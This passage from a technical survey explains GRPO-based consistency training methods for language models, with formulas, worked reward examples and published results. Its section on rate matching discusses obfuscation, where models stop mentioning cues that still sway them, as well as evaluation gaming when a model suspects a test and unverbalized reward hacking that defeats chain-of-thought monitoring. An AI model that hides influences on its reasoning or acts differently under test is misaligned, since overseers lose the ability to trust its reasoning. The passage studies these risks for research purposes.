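The developer can therefore sample some responses and make each one more probable in proportion to its reward. With few samples, the updates are erratic because any sampled response with a positive reward becomes more probable, even a mediocre one. Subtracting a baseline from every reward reduces this randomness. It doesn't change the average direction of the update, because the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the model's own responses is zero.

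Some methods train a second network to supply the baseline. GRPO gets it from a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt. It scores them, subtracts the group's mean reward $\bar R$ and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma_R$:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}.$$

Suppose the model answers the question about 2+2 four times, with the user's wrong guess in the prompt, and only the first response is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four responses are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

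Developers often make several updates from one batch of responses, so GRPO limits how far each batch can move the model. For token $t$ of response $i$, let $\rho_{i,t}$ be the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model wrote it. GRPO maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

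where clip holds the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token that had a probability of 0.5 in a good response gains nothing from rising above 0.6, and in a bad response nothing from falling below 0.4. The last term is optional and penalises distance from a reference model, usually the one that training started from.

### Why one score cannot locate the damage

Every token in a response gets the same advantage $A_i$. In the rectangle example, the student misread a blurred 8 as a 3 and so got the area wrong. If that response gets an advantage of −0.58, training penalises the misread digit, the correctly read 5 and the correct multiplication equally. On-policy distillation put almost all of the correction on the misread digit because it compared the clean and noisy inputs at each token, whereas the reward here is for the finished response as a whole.

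Comparing responses within a group helps a little in identifying which tokens are responsible for a response's score. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so for responses of equal length, the updates to a shared opening cancel out. After the responses diverge, each token receives its response's score whether or not the noise affected it. Over many groups, correct multiplication steps appear in both right and wrong answers, so the updates to them tend to cancel, but this takes many samples. Adding a reward for agreement does not help, because it also applies to the whole response.

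### Similar answers to reworded questions

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) introduced Paraphrased Set GRPO, which rewards a response for resembling the responses to other wordings of the same question. Researchers at Capital One and the University of Maryland developed it for systems that look up documents before answering. Rewording a question can change which documents such a system finds. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the documents found for two wordings of a question overlapped by only 32.5%.

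For $n$ wordings and $g$ responses to each, response $j$ to wording $i$ earns

$$r_{ij}=\frac{1}{(n-1)\,g}\sum_{u\neq i}\sum_{m=1}^{g}\operatorname{sim}(o_{ij},o_{um}),$$

its average similarity to every response $o_{um}$ to the other wordings. The similarity measure is BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts shared words and short phrases. Training used six wordings with four responses each, so a full calculation would compare each response with 20 others. The researchers compared it with three chosen at random, which gives the same reward on average. They then normalised the rewards separately within each wording. Where correct answers were available, they added a second reward of equal weight for word overlap with the correct answer.

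The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent. For the first four datasets, accuracy is the share of outputs that contain the correct answer. For the last two, which need longer answers, a larger model judged accuracy. That model also judged agreement, the share of response pairs that convey the same information.

| Dataset | Correctness rewarded | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Agreement before | Agreement after |
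|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Yes | 74.0 | 83.0 | 77.8 | 91.3 |
| HotpotQA | Yes | 42.0 | 48.0 | 62.5 | 73.6 |
| MuSiQue | Yes | 12.0 | 25.0 | 48.2 | 72.3 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Yes | 37.0 | 40.0 | 65.5 | 77.8 |
| ELI5 | No | 74.0 | 78.0 | 62.8 | 72.7 |
| Natural Questions | No | 61.0 | 59.0 | 53.2 | 59.3 |

Agreement rose on every dataset. On Natural Questions, it rose most when the wordings retrieved different documents, from 41.5% to 55.2%. When the documents mostly overlapped, it rose from 64.9% to 67.5%. The model therefore became less sensitive to what the search returned. The results have no error bars, so the small changes in accuracy on the last two datasets may be due to chance.

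A separate test on TriviaQA with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, used the agreement reward without a reward for correctness. Exact matches with the correct answer rose from 42.0% to 51.5%, but the share of outputs containing the correct answer rose only from 58.0% to 59.0%, so the model mostly learned to state its answers more cleanly. With both rewards, the share containing the correct answer reached 68.0%.

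Even the agreement-only run used some label information, because the larger model that reworded the short-answer questions was given the correct answers. Without them, it sometimes changed what a question asked, for example by replacing a person's nationality with their ethnic background. Accuracy on HotpotQA was 37.0% on the original questions, 36.4% on rewordings written with the answers, and 27.4% on rewordings written without them.

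### The same choice in any answer order

BCT did nothing for sensitivity to the order of answer options, where there is no cue to remove. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, address it by rewarding a model for choosing the same content wherever that content appears. They present each multiple-choice question in five orders: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC and DCBA. A program translates the letter in each response back to the option it stood for. Length and format adjustments aside, the reward is

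$$r=r_{\text{acc}}+\lambda\,r_{\text{con}}.$$

The first term is +1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one. The second is +1 if the choice is the single most common one across all orders and −1 otherwise, including in a tie. The default $\lambda$ is 1. When the model judges which of two texts is better, there are only two orders, and a pair of responses earns +1 for matching and −1 for differing.

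Their other change is to compute the mean and standard deviation over all orders together. Suppose a model judges two texts in both orders and always picks whichever comes first. Ordinary GRPO treats each order as a separate group. The choices are all right in one group and all wrong in the other, so every advantage is zero and training doesn't correct the bias. Pooling the correctness rewards across both orders gives the right choices an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1.

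The next table, also in percent, gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In MT-Bench, the model compares two chatbot replies. GPQA contains hard science questions, and TinyMMLU is a short version of MMLU. Consistency on MT-Bench is the share of pairs judged the same way in both orders of the replies. On GPQA and TinyMMLU, it is the share of the 24 possible orders of the answer options that give the most common answer, averaged over questions.

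| Training | MT-Bench accuracy | MT-Bench consistency | GPQA accuracy | GPQA consistency | TinyMMLU accuracy | TinyMMLU consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6 | 25.2 | 27.3 | 40.0 | 54.2 | 68.9 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 75.7 | 80.6 | 29.5 | 55.6 | 67.3 | 77.9 |
| With agreement reward | 75.2 | 83.1 | 29.9 | 56.4 | 67.1 | 78.8 |
| With pooled advantages | 76.6 | 84.2 | 30.7 | 57.1 | 67.5 | 79.4 |
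| With both | 77.6 | 88.0 | 32.1 | 57.2 | 67.9 | 81.9 |

Ordinary GRPO, which rewards correctness, produced most of the improvement. A model that answers correctly in every order is also consistent, so rewarding correctness alone greatly improves consistency when an answer key exists. The two additions raised consistency by a further 7.4 points on MT-Bench and 1.6 points on GPQA.

The consistency is partly specific to the kind of change used in training, where moving an option also changed its letter. On PreferenceBench, another judging test, the trained model was 87.2% consistent when both changed. Its consistency was 62.8% when Zheng and colleagues changed only the letters and 66.9% when they changed only the positions.

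### Equal information content

Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, wanted a model to give equally informative advice to men and women. They compared answers to pairs of questions that differ only in the stated gender, such as a question about colleges that ends with "I am a boy" or "I am a girl". To measure information content, they use Shannon entropy, which is higher when a response draws on more symbols and uses them more evenly. If symbol $s$ makes up a share $f_s$ of response $r$, the entropy is

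$$H(r)=-\sum_s f_s\log f_s.$$

The reward is

$$R=\alpha H_{\text{norm}}+\beta F_{\text{norm}},\qquad \alpha+\beta=1.$$

Here $H_{\text{norm}}$ is the entropy rescaled to between 0 and 1, and $F_{\text{norm}}$ is 1 minus the rescaled difference in entropy between the two versions' responses. The $\beta$ in this formula is a reward weight, separate from the $\beta$ that weights GRPO's KL penalty.

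Equal entropy is weak evidence that two responses give the same advice. "Sell the shares and keep the house" and "keep the shares and sell the house" recommend opposite things, but their entropies match because they use the same words and letters equally often. The measure would not detect this kind of unequal treatment.

The one-billion-parameter model in the experiment also had little inconsistency to remove. On job questions, mean entropy was 4.56 for men and 4.62 for women before training, and 4.56 for both afterwards. On investment questions, it was 4.35 for men and 4.56 for women before training, and 4.45 and 4.48 afterwards. Neither gap was statistically significant at the 5% level before training. Of the 51 questions in the results, three showed a significant difference before training and two did afterwards, and chance alone would produce two or three.

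None of these three methods designates one input as clean. Paraphrased Set GRPO starts from an original question but rewards similarity among its rewordings. Permutation-Aware GRPO treats the original answer order the same as the other four, though the answer key provides an outside reference. In the gender experiment, a question that mentioned no gender would have been a natural clean input, but the reward compares only the male and female versions. On their own, the agreement terms reward responses for matching each other, regardless of what they agree on.

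### How normalisation enlarges small bonuses

Dividing by the standard deviation can stop a large correctness reward from dominating a small agreement bonus. Suppose all four responses to a noisy prompt are wrong, so each has a task reward of 0, and their agreement bonuses are 0.18, 0.10, 0.18 and 0.10.

| Response | Task reward | Bonus | Difference from the mean of 0.14 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
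| 1 | 0 | 0.18 | +0.04 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.04 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.18 | +0.04 | +1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.04 | −1 |

The standard deviation is 0.04, so the advantages are +1, −1, +1 and −1. Two correct and two wrong answers, scored 1 and 0 with no bonus, would get the same advantages. Training therefore reinforces two wrong answers as strongly as two correct answers. Without the bonus, the group would have had no effect on training.

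Making the bonus smaller does not solve the problem. If every bonus were a hundred times smaller, the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor and the advantages would still be about ±1. (In practice, developers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and this eventually damps the effect.)

The bonus has much less effect in a group with both right and wrong answers. If two correct responses score 1.18 and 1.10 and two wrong ones score 0.18 and 0.10, the advantages are about +1.08, +0.92, −0.92 and −1.08. In a group where every answer is right, the bonus only affects which right answers are favoured. The danger is therefore greatest on prompts where the model always fails, and noise makes such prompts more common. A bonus for a wrong answer is not always harmful, since the response may have moved closer to sound reasoning, but a shared mistake can earn the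 same bonus.

Permutation-Aware GRPO sets all advantages to zero when a group's standard deviation falls below a threshold, which would include the example above if the threshold were higher than 0.04. It still rewards agreement on a wrong answer. At the default weight, a wrong choice that matches the majority gets −1 for accuracy and +1 for agreement, a total of 0. A correct choice in the minority also gets 0. Suppose that out of ten responses, five give one wrong answer, three give the right answer and two give other wrong answers. The first eight get 0 and the last two get −2, so the wrong majority and the right minority both have an advantage of +0.5. EchoDistill uses a correctness gate, which rewards agreement only when the answer is right.

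### A model that always gives the same reply

In an extreme case, a model might answer every prompt with the same empty reply, such as "It depends." If identical texts have a similarity of 1, every response earns the highest possible agreement reward. The rewards within a group are then all equal, so the advantages are zero and agreement training cannot move the model out of this state.

Training can also lead a model to rely on a stock reply. Suppose the model gives this reply with probability $p$ and otherwise writes something unlike any of its other responses. The stock reply then gets an average similarity reward of $p$, and every other response gets 0. However small $p$ is, the stock reply tends to score above the mean, so training makes it more common, which raises its reward further.

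Different reward terms block this outcome to different degrees:

- A correctness reward makes the stock reply worse than a right answer. In Paraphrased Set GRPO with equal weights, the reply earns 1 for agreement and 0 for correctness, while a right answer given consistently can earn 2.
- Translating letters into content prevents a similar trick in Permutation-Aware GRPO. A model that always answers "A" chooses options A, B, C, D and D across the five orders, so three-fifths of its responses get the agreement penalty.
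- The entropy term in information-consistent GRPO penalises a literally blank reply, which has an entropy of zero. It does not require the reply to be relevant, and a long generic answer or a string of varied nonsense could score well.
- A KL penalty makes it costly to move far from the original model's responses, but it does not make a useless consensus impossible.

For long answers, Paraphrased Set GRPO had only the KL penalty, with a weight of 0.05. The researchers warn against choosing this weight by the training reward, because the agreement reward rises as the penalty falls. They recommend checking accuracy on separate questions and watching for responses that become more alike in wording while their accuracy or agreement in meaning gets worse. Their model did not seem to have collapsed. After training on Natural Questions, its judged accuracy on ELI5 was 74.0%, the same as before training,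 and its agreement there rose from 62.8% to 69.5%. They suggest that agreement favours correct answers because invented ones vary more between wordings of the question. This does not hold when the model makes the same mistake every time, as happened with Hejabi and colleagues' majority vote on WiC.

### Rewarding only correctness under corrupted context

When a program can check the answer, a developer can leave agreement out altogether, corrupt the context and reward the model for being right anyway. In Guided Adversarial Self-Play (GASP), which Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, introduced, the same model also learns to write the corruptions. Training uses mathematics problems that the original model solved in four attempts out of four, so that a later failure is more likely to come from the corruption than from the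 problem. Each episode has four steps:

1. The model writes a correct solution, and the program cuts it off at the start or after a quarter, a half or three-quarters of the text.
2. Acting as the "polluter", the model rewrites the next tenth or so of the solution to contain a plausible mistake.
3. Acting as the "agent", the model continues from the corrupted text and earns 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.
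4. The polluter earns 1 when the agent fails, so it has to find new kinds of mistake as the agent improves.

At first the agent almost never recovers, so GRPO gets many groups in which every reward is zero. If the agent recovered 2% of the time, only 15% of groups of eight would contain a success. GASP therefore adds a second objective. Given the correct and corrupted passages side by side, the model writes a short repair. Training then makes that repair more probable when the model is given only the corrupted passage. This objective closely resembles BCT because the same model, with access to the clean text, produces the target.

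The next table gives the percentage of problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, that each model solved after GPT-5 corrupted the model's partial solution.

| Model | Untrained | Correctness reward only | With repairs by GPT-5 | With the model's own repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.4 | 34.4 | 52.7 | 95.6 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 14.3 | 36.7 | 56.0 | 98.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.8 | 40.5 | 61.4 | 98.2 |
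| Qwen3-8B | 14.7 | 44.4 | 66.9 | 98.7 |

The correctness reward helped, but the repairs made the larger difference, and the model's own repairs worked much better than those of GPT-5, a stronger model. Li and colleagues explain that GPT-5's repairs were less probable under the model being trained, so learning them required larger changes and slowed progress. Accuracy on uncorrupted GSM8K problems also rose, from 77.2% to 82.9% for Qwen3-4B.

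These scores mainly cover questions that the model solves reliably without corruption, so they do not measure accuracy on all problems. Some of the starting scores are also surprisingly low. Qwen3-4B scored 19.8% on lightly edited questions from CommonsenseQA, about what guessing among five options would give, and GASP raised its score to 94.7%. A drop to chance after light edits is much larger than the other robustness results here would suggest, so the size of the gain needs confirmation.

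Seirênes leaves the solution alone and adds a misleading hint to the question. One model again plays both roles. It answers the original question several times, writes hints meant to lead itself astray, and then answers the question with each hint attached. The correctness reward applies to the answers with and without hints, and GRPO normalises the answers to each hinted prompt separately. A hint earns

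$$\hat p(q)-\hat p(q,h),$$

the success rate on the plain question minus the success rate with the hint. If the model solves a question seven times out of eight without a hint and three times out of eight with it, the hint earns 0.5. If the model solves the plain question only once in eight attempts, no hint can earn more than 0.125. This directs the hint-writing towards questions the model can solve but does not solve robustly.

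Zhang and colleagues report average gains of 10.2, 9.1 and 7.2 points across seven mathematics benchmarks for models of three sizes, from 4 to 30 billion parameters. Hints written by the smallest trained model also lowered the accuracy of leading GPT and Gemini models by about 4 to 5 points. The benchmarks measure mathematical ability, not how much hints still lower the trained model's accuracy.

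Seirênes designates one input as clean and uses it to measure how much a hint hurts performance and to maintain the model's ordinary ability. On noisy inputs, it trains the model towards the correct answer. The model can therefore learn to answer a question correctly with a hint even if it got the question wrong without one, which it would not learn by copying its clean answer.

### What a clean input adds when answers cannot be checked

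GASP and Seirênes need an answer key, and tasks such as wording a refusal don't have one. Without a key, training can reward either agreement among the responses to the variants or agreement with the response to a clean input.

The two can conflict. Suppose the question about 2+2 comes in six versions, one clean and five that hint strongly at the wrong option, A. The model gives the correct option, B, a probability of 0.9 on the clean version and 0.3 on each of the others. The table shows the average reward for each answer if a match earns 1 and a mismatch earns 0.

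| Prompt and comparison | Reward for B (correct) | Reward for A (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt, compared with the five hinted prompts | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Hinted prompt, compared with the other five prompts | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Hinted prompt, compared with the clean prompt only | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Most of the variants share the same bias, so rewarding mutual agreement favours the wrong answer on every prompt, including the clean one, which the model had answered correctly. If the clean answers are used as a fixed target instead, the model's answers to the hinted prompts move towards the correct answer, B, and the reward puts no direct pressure on its answer to the clean prompt.

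A fixed clean target also removes the incentive to collapse to a stock answer such as "It depends", which gets no reward on a hinted prompt unless the original model gave it on the clean one. This protection is lost if the target is the current model's clean answer, because training can then change both answers together. The reward can also compare how often a behaviour occurs on clean and noisy prompts, as rate matching does, instead of comparing texts word for word.

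## Matching how often a behaviour occurs

BCT trains a model to reproduce the answer it gave to the clean prompt, and that answer cannot mention a cue the model had not seen. Suppose the noisy prompt contains "I like answer A, but what do you think?" and the model would normally begin with "You prefer A, so let me check that first." The saved answer starts with the calculation instead. Training on it makes the model less likely to mention the user's preference, as well as less likely to choose the wrong answer.

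The model may stop writing about the user's opinion and still pick A because of it. Imran and colleagues use the term "obfuscation" for when a model learns not to mention a cue that still influences it. ACT carries a similar risk because it trains the model to process the noisy prompt as if the cue were absent.

Obfuscation matters to anyone who checks a model by reading its reasoning. A reader can easily catch "The user prefers A, so I'll go with A", but an argument for A that doesn't mention the user looks like an ordinary mistake. Several of OpenAI's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models, include results on how well the models' reasoning supports this kind of monitoring. Imran and colleagues are most concerned about evaluation gaming, in which a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. One of the best signs of evaluation gaming is a written remark that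 the prompt looks like a test, and BCT could train the model to leave that remark out.

### How much influence goes unmentioned

The harm also depends on how often the cue still works. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, combine the two rates as

$$\text{unmentioned influence}=(1-m)\,s,$$

where $s$ is the share of responses that the cue sways and $m$ is the share of those that acknowledge its influence. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with BCT on two kinds of cue and tested it on five others. The mention rate $m$ fell from 8% to 4%, but $s$ fell from 10% to 2.5%. Unmentioned influence therefore dropped from about 9% of responses to about 2.5%. By this measure BCT helped, although the model had rarely mentioned cues to begin with, so there was little openness to lose.

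The results changed when Turpin and colleagues applied reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for following wrong cues. The BCT-trained model learned to follow them at least 99% of the time and mentioned them in only 1% of cases, so almost all of the influence went unmentioned. Unmentioned influence was 88% for a model without BCT and 6% for one first trained on reasoning edited to acknowledge the cue. BCT's effect on mentions is therefore most harmful when later training teaches the model to follow cues again.

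### A reward for closing the gap

Rate Matching Consistency Training (RMCT), which Imran and colleagues propose as an alternative, trains the model to show one chosen behaviour equally often on clean and noisy prompts. The behaviour must be something a program can detect in a finished response, such as choosing the option that the cue favours. Let $T_i$ be 1 if response $i$ shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The program samples $N$ responses to the noisy prompt and computes the rate

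$$p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}T_i.$$

It computes the target rate $p_{\text{ref}}$ in the same way from responses to the clean prompt. Each response to the noisy prompt then earns

$$r_i=-(p-p_{\text{ref}})(T_i-p).$$

Suppose the model picks the favoured option in 40% of its responses to the noisy prompt and 5% of its responses to the clean one, a gap of 0.35. A response that picks the favoured option receives $-0.35\times 0.60=-0.21$, and one that picks another option receives $-0.35\times(-0.40)=+0.14$. The average is $0.4\times(-0.21)+0.6\times 0.14=0$.

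The formula comes from minimising $\tfrac12(p-p_{\text{ref}})^2$ with the target held fixed. The gradient of this quantity is $(p-p_{\text{ref}})\nabla_\theta p$, and for a response $y$ to the noisy prompt $\tilde x$,

$$\nabla_\theta p=\mathbb{E}_y\big[(T-p)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)\big].$$

The weight on each response, $r_i$, is the product of the two with its sign reversed, because training should shrink the gap. The program uses a measured rate instead of the true one, which introduces an error of order $1/N$. This error is small at the 128 responses per prompt that Imran and colleagues use.

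If the noisy rate were below the clean rate, the signs would flip and training would favour the cued option. The aim is for the model to choose that option as often as it would without the cue.

The reward depends only on the final choice. The response "You prefer A, but 2+2 is 4, so the answer is B" gets the same +0.14 as one that chooses B without referring to the user, whereas BCT would make the first half of that sentence less likely. RMCT also doesn't need a clean prompt, because it can use the average rate across several versions of a question as the target.

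### What normalisation does to the size of the gap

RMCT uses GRPO, and dividing rewards by their standard deviation could remove the size of the gap. For one question, the standard deviation of the rewards is

$$|p-p_{\text{ref}}|\sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

or 0.171 in the example. Normalising that question alone would give advantages of −1.22 for following the cue and +0.82 for not following it. With a clean rate of 39% instead of 5%, the rewards would shrink to −0.006 and +0.004, but the advantages would be exactly the same.

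Imran and colleagues' paper says that normalisation proceeds as usual, and its appendix on training settings gives no further detail. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) ran the released training program and report in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* that it normalises over all the noisy-prompt responses in a batch of four questions. The table shows the effect for an invented batch in which the noisy rate is always 40%.

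| Clean rate | Gap | Advantage for following the cue | Advantage for not following it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.35 | −2.35 | +1.57 |
| 30% | 0.10 | −0.67 | +0.45 |
| 38% | 0.02 | −0.13 | +0.09 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Within a batch, questions with larger gaps still get larger updates. But normalisation removes the overall scale of the gaps, as it did for small agreement bonuses, and this could cause trouble late in training. A measured rate of 40% from 128 responses has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so a question with no true gap will usually show a small one, in either direction. Once the real gaps have closed, normalisation scales up these chance differences until they produce updates as large as the real gaps did. A KL penalty and a short run of 16 updates limited the possible damage in Imran and colleagues' experiment.

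### Following and mentioning cues after training

Imran and colleagues used questions from two reasoning datasets to train Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b to resist one kind of cue, an argument for a wrong option. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic benchmark. The test covered the training cue and five others from Chua and colleagues' set, including a suggested answer and a wrong answer planted in the model's own earlier turn.

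The model answered each question once with the cue and once without it. The switch rate is the share of questions on which it chose the favoured option only when the cue was present. The mention rate is the share of those questions on which the response included text that would make no sense without the cue. The table shows how each rate changed.

| Measure | Llama, BCT | Llama, RMCT | gpt-oss, BCT | gpt-oss, RMCT |
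|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch rate, training cue | Larger fall | Smaller fall | Larger fall | Smaller fall |
| Switch rate, average of other cues | Fall | Similar fall | No significant change | Fall |
| Mention rate, training cue | Large fall | No significant fall | Large fall | Significant fall |
| Mention rate, average of other cues | Large fall | No significant fall | Large fall | Significant rise |

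BCT's average on gpt-oss was poor mainly because the model followed the planted earlier answer more after training than before. This cue is the only one that spans several turns of conversation. RMCT reduced its influence.

Imran and colleagues trained control models with each method on two copies of the clean prompt. The BCT control mentioned cues about as often as the original model, so the fall in mentions came from pairing clean answers with noisy prompts, not from fine-tuning in general.

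Chance switches make the mention rate harder to interpret. The models answered at most about a quarter of the clean questions correctly, and a model that is close to guessing will sometimes choose the favoured option only when the cue is present, even if the cue didn't influence it. If training removes real influence, chance switches make up a larger share of the remaining switches, so the mention rate could fall without any obfuscation. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, because on Llama both methods reduced switching on unfamiliar cues by similar amounts, but only BCT reduced mentions.

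The measure also counts indirect references that a reader who did not know about the cue would miss, so Imran and colleagues caution that BCT may harm monitoring less than the fall in mentions suggests. When they trained on two kinds of cue instead of one, RMCT also lowered mentions, though by much less than BCT.

### The size of the effect and its cost

Gupta and colleagues recomputed switch rates from the evaluation logs that Imran and colleagues released, and also repeated the training. Prakhar Gupta is an author of both papers. The model is apparently Llama, the only model used in both papers. The table gives switch rates in percent. Where it shows two figures, they come from two evaluations of the same trained model.

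| RMCT learning rate | Training cue, original logs | Training cue, repeat | Other cues, original logs | Other cues, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.0 | 65.0 | not given | 41.9 |
| 0.0001 | 32.5, 34.6 | 49.7 | 43.8, 41.4 | 41.4 |
| 0.000286 | 14.1, 13.2 | 36.2 | 32.0, 32.2 | 37.5 |

In the repeat, RMCT again made the model follow the training cue less, but the effect was much smaller. A second repeat at the higher learning rate gave 35.0% on the training cue. Gupta and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including variation between such short runs and rounding when they merged the trained changes into the model's weights. The evidence for an effect on other cues is weaker. There was no such effect at the lower learning rate, and in the repeat at the higher rate, the margins of error before and after training overlap.

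RMCT needs few questions but many rollouts per question. Imran and colleagues used 64 questions, each with a clean and a noisy prompt, and 128 rollouts per prompt, or 16,384 in total. Half of these only measured the clean rate. BCT used 2,048 cued examples and as many general instruction-following examples, and in their tuning runs it needed about 2,000 cued examples to reduce switching significantly. They estimate that RMCT takes about four times as much compute as BCT, so it suits cases where compute is plentiful but good pairs of prompts are scarce.

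### Matching the rate without better answers

Gupta and colleagues also compared RMCT with three other methods on the same 1,213 training questions. Both models gave a single letter without reasoning, so this experiment could not measure how often they mentioned the cue. The researchers used a suggested answer as the training cue and tested whether the effect carried over to five other kinds of cue. The table shows how often a wrong cue led a model to give the cued option, as a percentage of the questions it answered correctly without the cue.

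| Training | Gemma 2 2B, training cue | Gemma 2 2B, other cues | Llama 3.1 8B, training cue | Llama 3.1 8B, other cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 54.6 | 55.5 | 42.1 |
| BCT | 11.6 | 42.1 | 35.0 | 42.1 |
| ACT | 24.1 | 47.9 | 23.6 | 32.6 |
| Matching attention patterns | 25.7 | 48.6 | 27.4 | 34.8 |
| RMCT | 9.1 | 28.2 | 4.2 | 18.8 |

RMCT did best in every column and used about 310,000 rollouts per run. The ranking may partly reflect differences in settings, since each method kept its authors' configuration.

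On Gemma, much of RMCT's lead on other cues came from the model's tendency to answer D, which it did on 54% of questions without a cue. A model that always gives the same letter matches the rates perfectly, and training collapsed to this at several higher learning rates. The target did not prevent this because it came from the current model and not the original one.

Imran and colleagues offer an optional remedy, an anchor reward that pulls the clean rate back towards its value before training. They left it out of their experiments because they did not expect the clean rate to drift much. When Gupta and colleagues tried it on Gemma, the most common letter's share of answers fell to 30%, but higher learning rates still produced models that failed to give usable answers.

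RMCT also penalises a model for accepting good advice. If a hint names the correct answer and raises the model's rate of choosing it from 30% to 80%, each correct response receives $-0.5\times 0.2=-0.10$ and each response that avoids the correct option receives +0.40. On questions that Llama had answered wrongly without a cue, RMCT reduced the rate at which it followed correct hints from 58% to 5%, and wrong hints from 56% to 5%. The other three methods also failed to distinguish correct hints from wrong ones.

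### When mentioning a cue goes with following it

RMCT leaves mentions of the cue unaffected only if they are not closely tied to the behaviour it trains. In the earlier example, with rewards of −0.21 and +0.14, the average reward for responses that mention the cue depends on which responses mention it. The shares below are invented.

| Cue-following responses that mention it | Other responses that mention it | Average reward with a mention | Average reward without one |
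|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | −0.16 | +0.12 |
| 100% | 0% | −0.21 | +0.14 |
| 10% | 90% | +0.12 | −0.16 |

In the second and third rows, responses that mention the cue receive lower rewards on average, even though the reward formula contains no term for mentions. In the last row, the model mostly mentions the cue to reject it, and training favours mentions.

A response that follows the cue without mentioning it receives the same −0.21 as one that mentions it, so training does not directly reward silence. The pressure towards silence arises because GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. If "the argument for A is persuasive" usually comes before a choice of A, training makes that sentence less likely along with the choice. On some later questions, the model may still choose A without writing the sentence first.

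This could explain why gpt-oss mentioned the training cue less after RMCT. The cue was an argument for a wrong option, and a model that relies on an argument is likely to discuss it. Imran and colleagues do not report how often responses that did not follow the cue mentioned it, so this explanation is untested.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* shows a similar effect in three other training environments. The reward combined a score for solving the task with a penalty for a property of the final output. A monitor applied the same check to the reasoning but never affected the reward. The tasks required the penalised behaviour, so if the reasoning stopped showing it while the reward stayed high, the reasoning was obfuscated. The paper calls this effect feedback spillover.

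Imran and colleagues recommend choosing behaviours defined by the outcome, never by the reasoning, and suggest also rewarding the model for mentioning a cue it has detected. They developed RMCT with evaluation gaming in mind but have not yet tested it on that problem, which may be a hard case. If a model behaves differently only after writing "this looks like a test", the remark and the behaviour almost always occur together, as in the third row of the table.

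## Distillation and a gated reward combined in EchoDistill

Comparing a student with its teacher at every token locates the word where a response went wrong, provided the teacher is right. A reward based on an answer key doesn't depend on the teacher, but it gives the whole response a single score. EchoDistill, the audio method by Luo and colleagues, combines the two. The student answers questions about noisy recordings, while a frozen copy of the same model receives the clean recordings and acts as the teacher. The method then uses an answer key to determine which responses can earn a bonus for agreeing with the teacher.

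### What happens in one update

One training question asks what is producing a sound and offers four options: airplane, motorcycle, train and sports car. The correct answer is airplane. The training data hold the clean recording $a$ and a copy $\tilde a$ with the sound of water added. For a question $x$, the student first writes $K$ responses to the noisy recording,

$$y_k\sim\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(\cdot\mid x,\tilde a),\qquad k=1,\dots,K,$$

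where $\theta_{\text{old}}$ stands for its weights at the start of the update. A program checks each response against the answer key and gives it a task reward $r_k$.

The teacher, with the original weights $\theta_0$, then reads each response while hearing the clean recording. The distillation loss is the average divergence between the two models' next-token distributions,

$$D_k(\theta)=\frac{1}{|y_k|}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x,a,y_{k,<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\tilde a,y_{k,<t})\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}=\frac1K\sum_k D_k(\theta).$$

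This is on-policy distillation with forward KL, whereas NOPD and OPCT use reverse KL. If the teacher assigns "airplane" a probability of 0.80 and the student assigns it 0.35, a small gradient step raises the student's logit for that word by 0.45 times the step size.

The same divergence also provides a consistency score between 0 and 1,

$$s_k=\operatorname{sg}\big[e^{-D_k(\theta_{\text{old}})}\big].$$

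A divergence of zero gives a score of 1, and a divergence of 0.69 nats gives 0.5. The program computes the score with the old weights, so the reward doesn't shift during the update. The shaped reward is

$$\bar r_k=\operatorname{clip}(r_k+\beta\,b_k\,s_k,\,-1,\,2).$$

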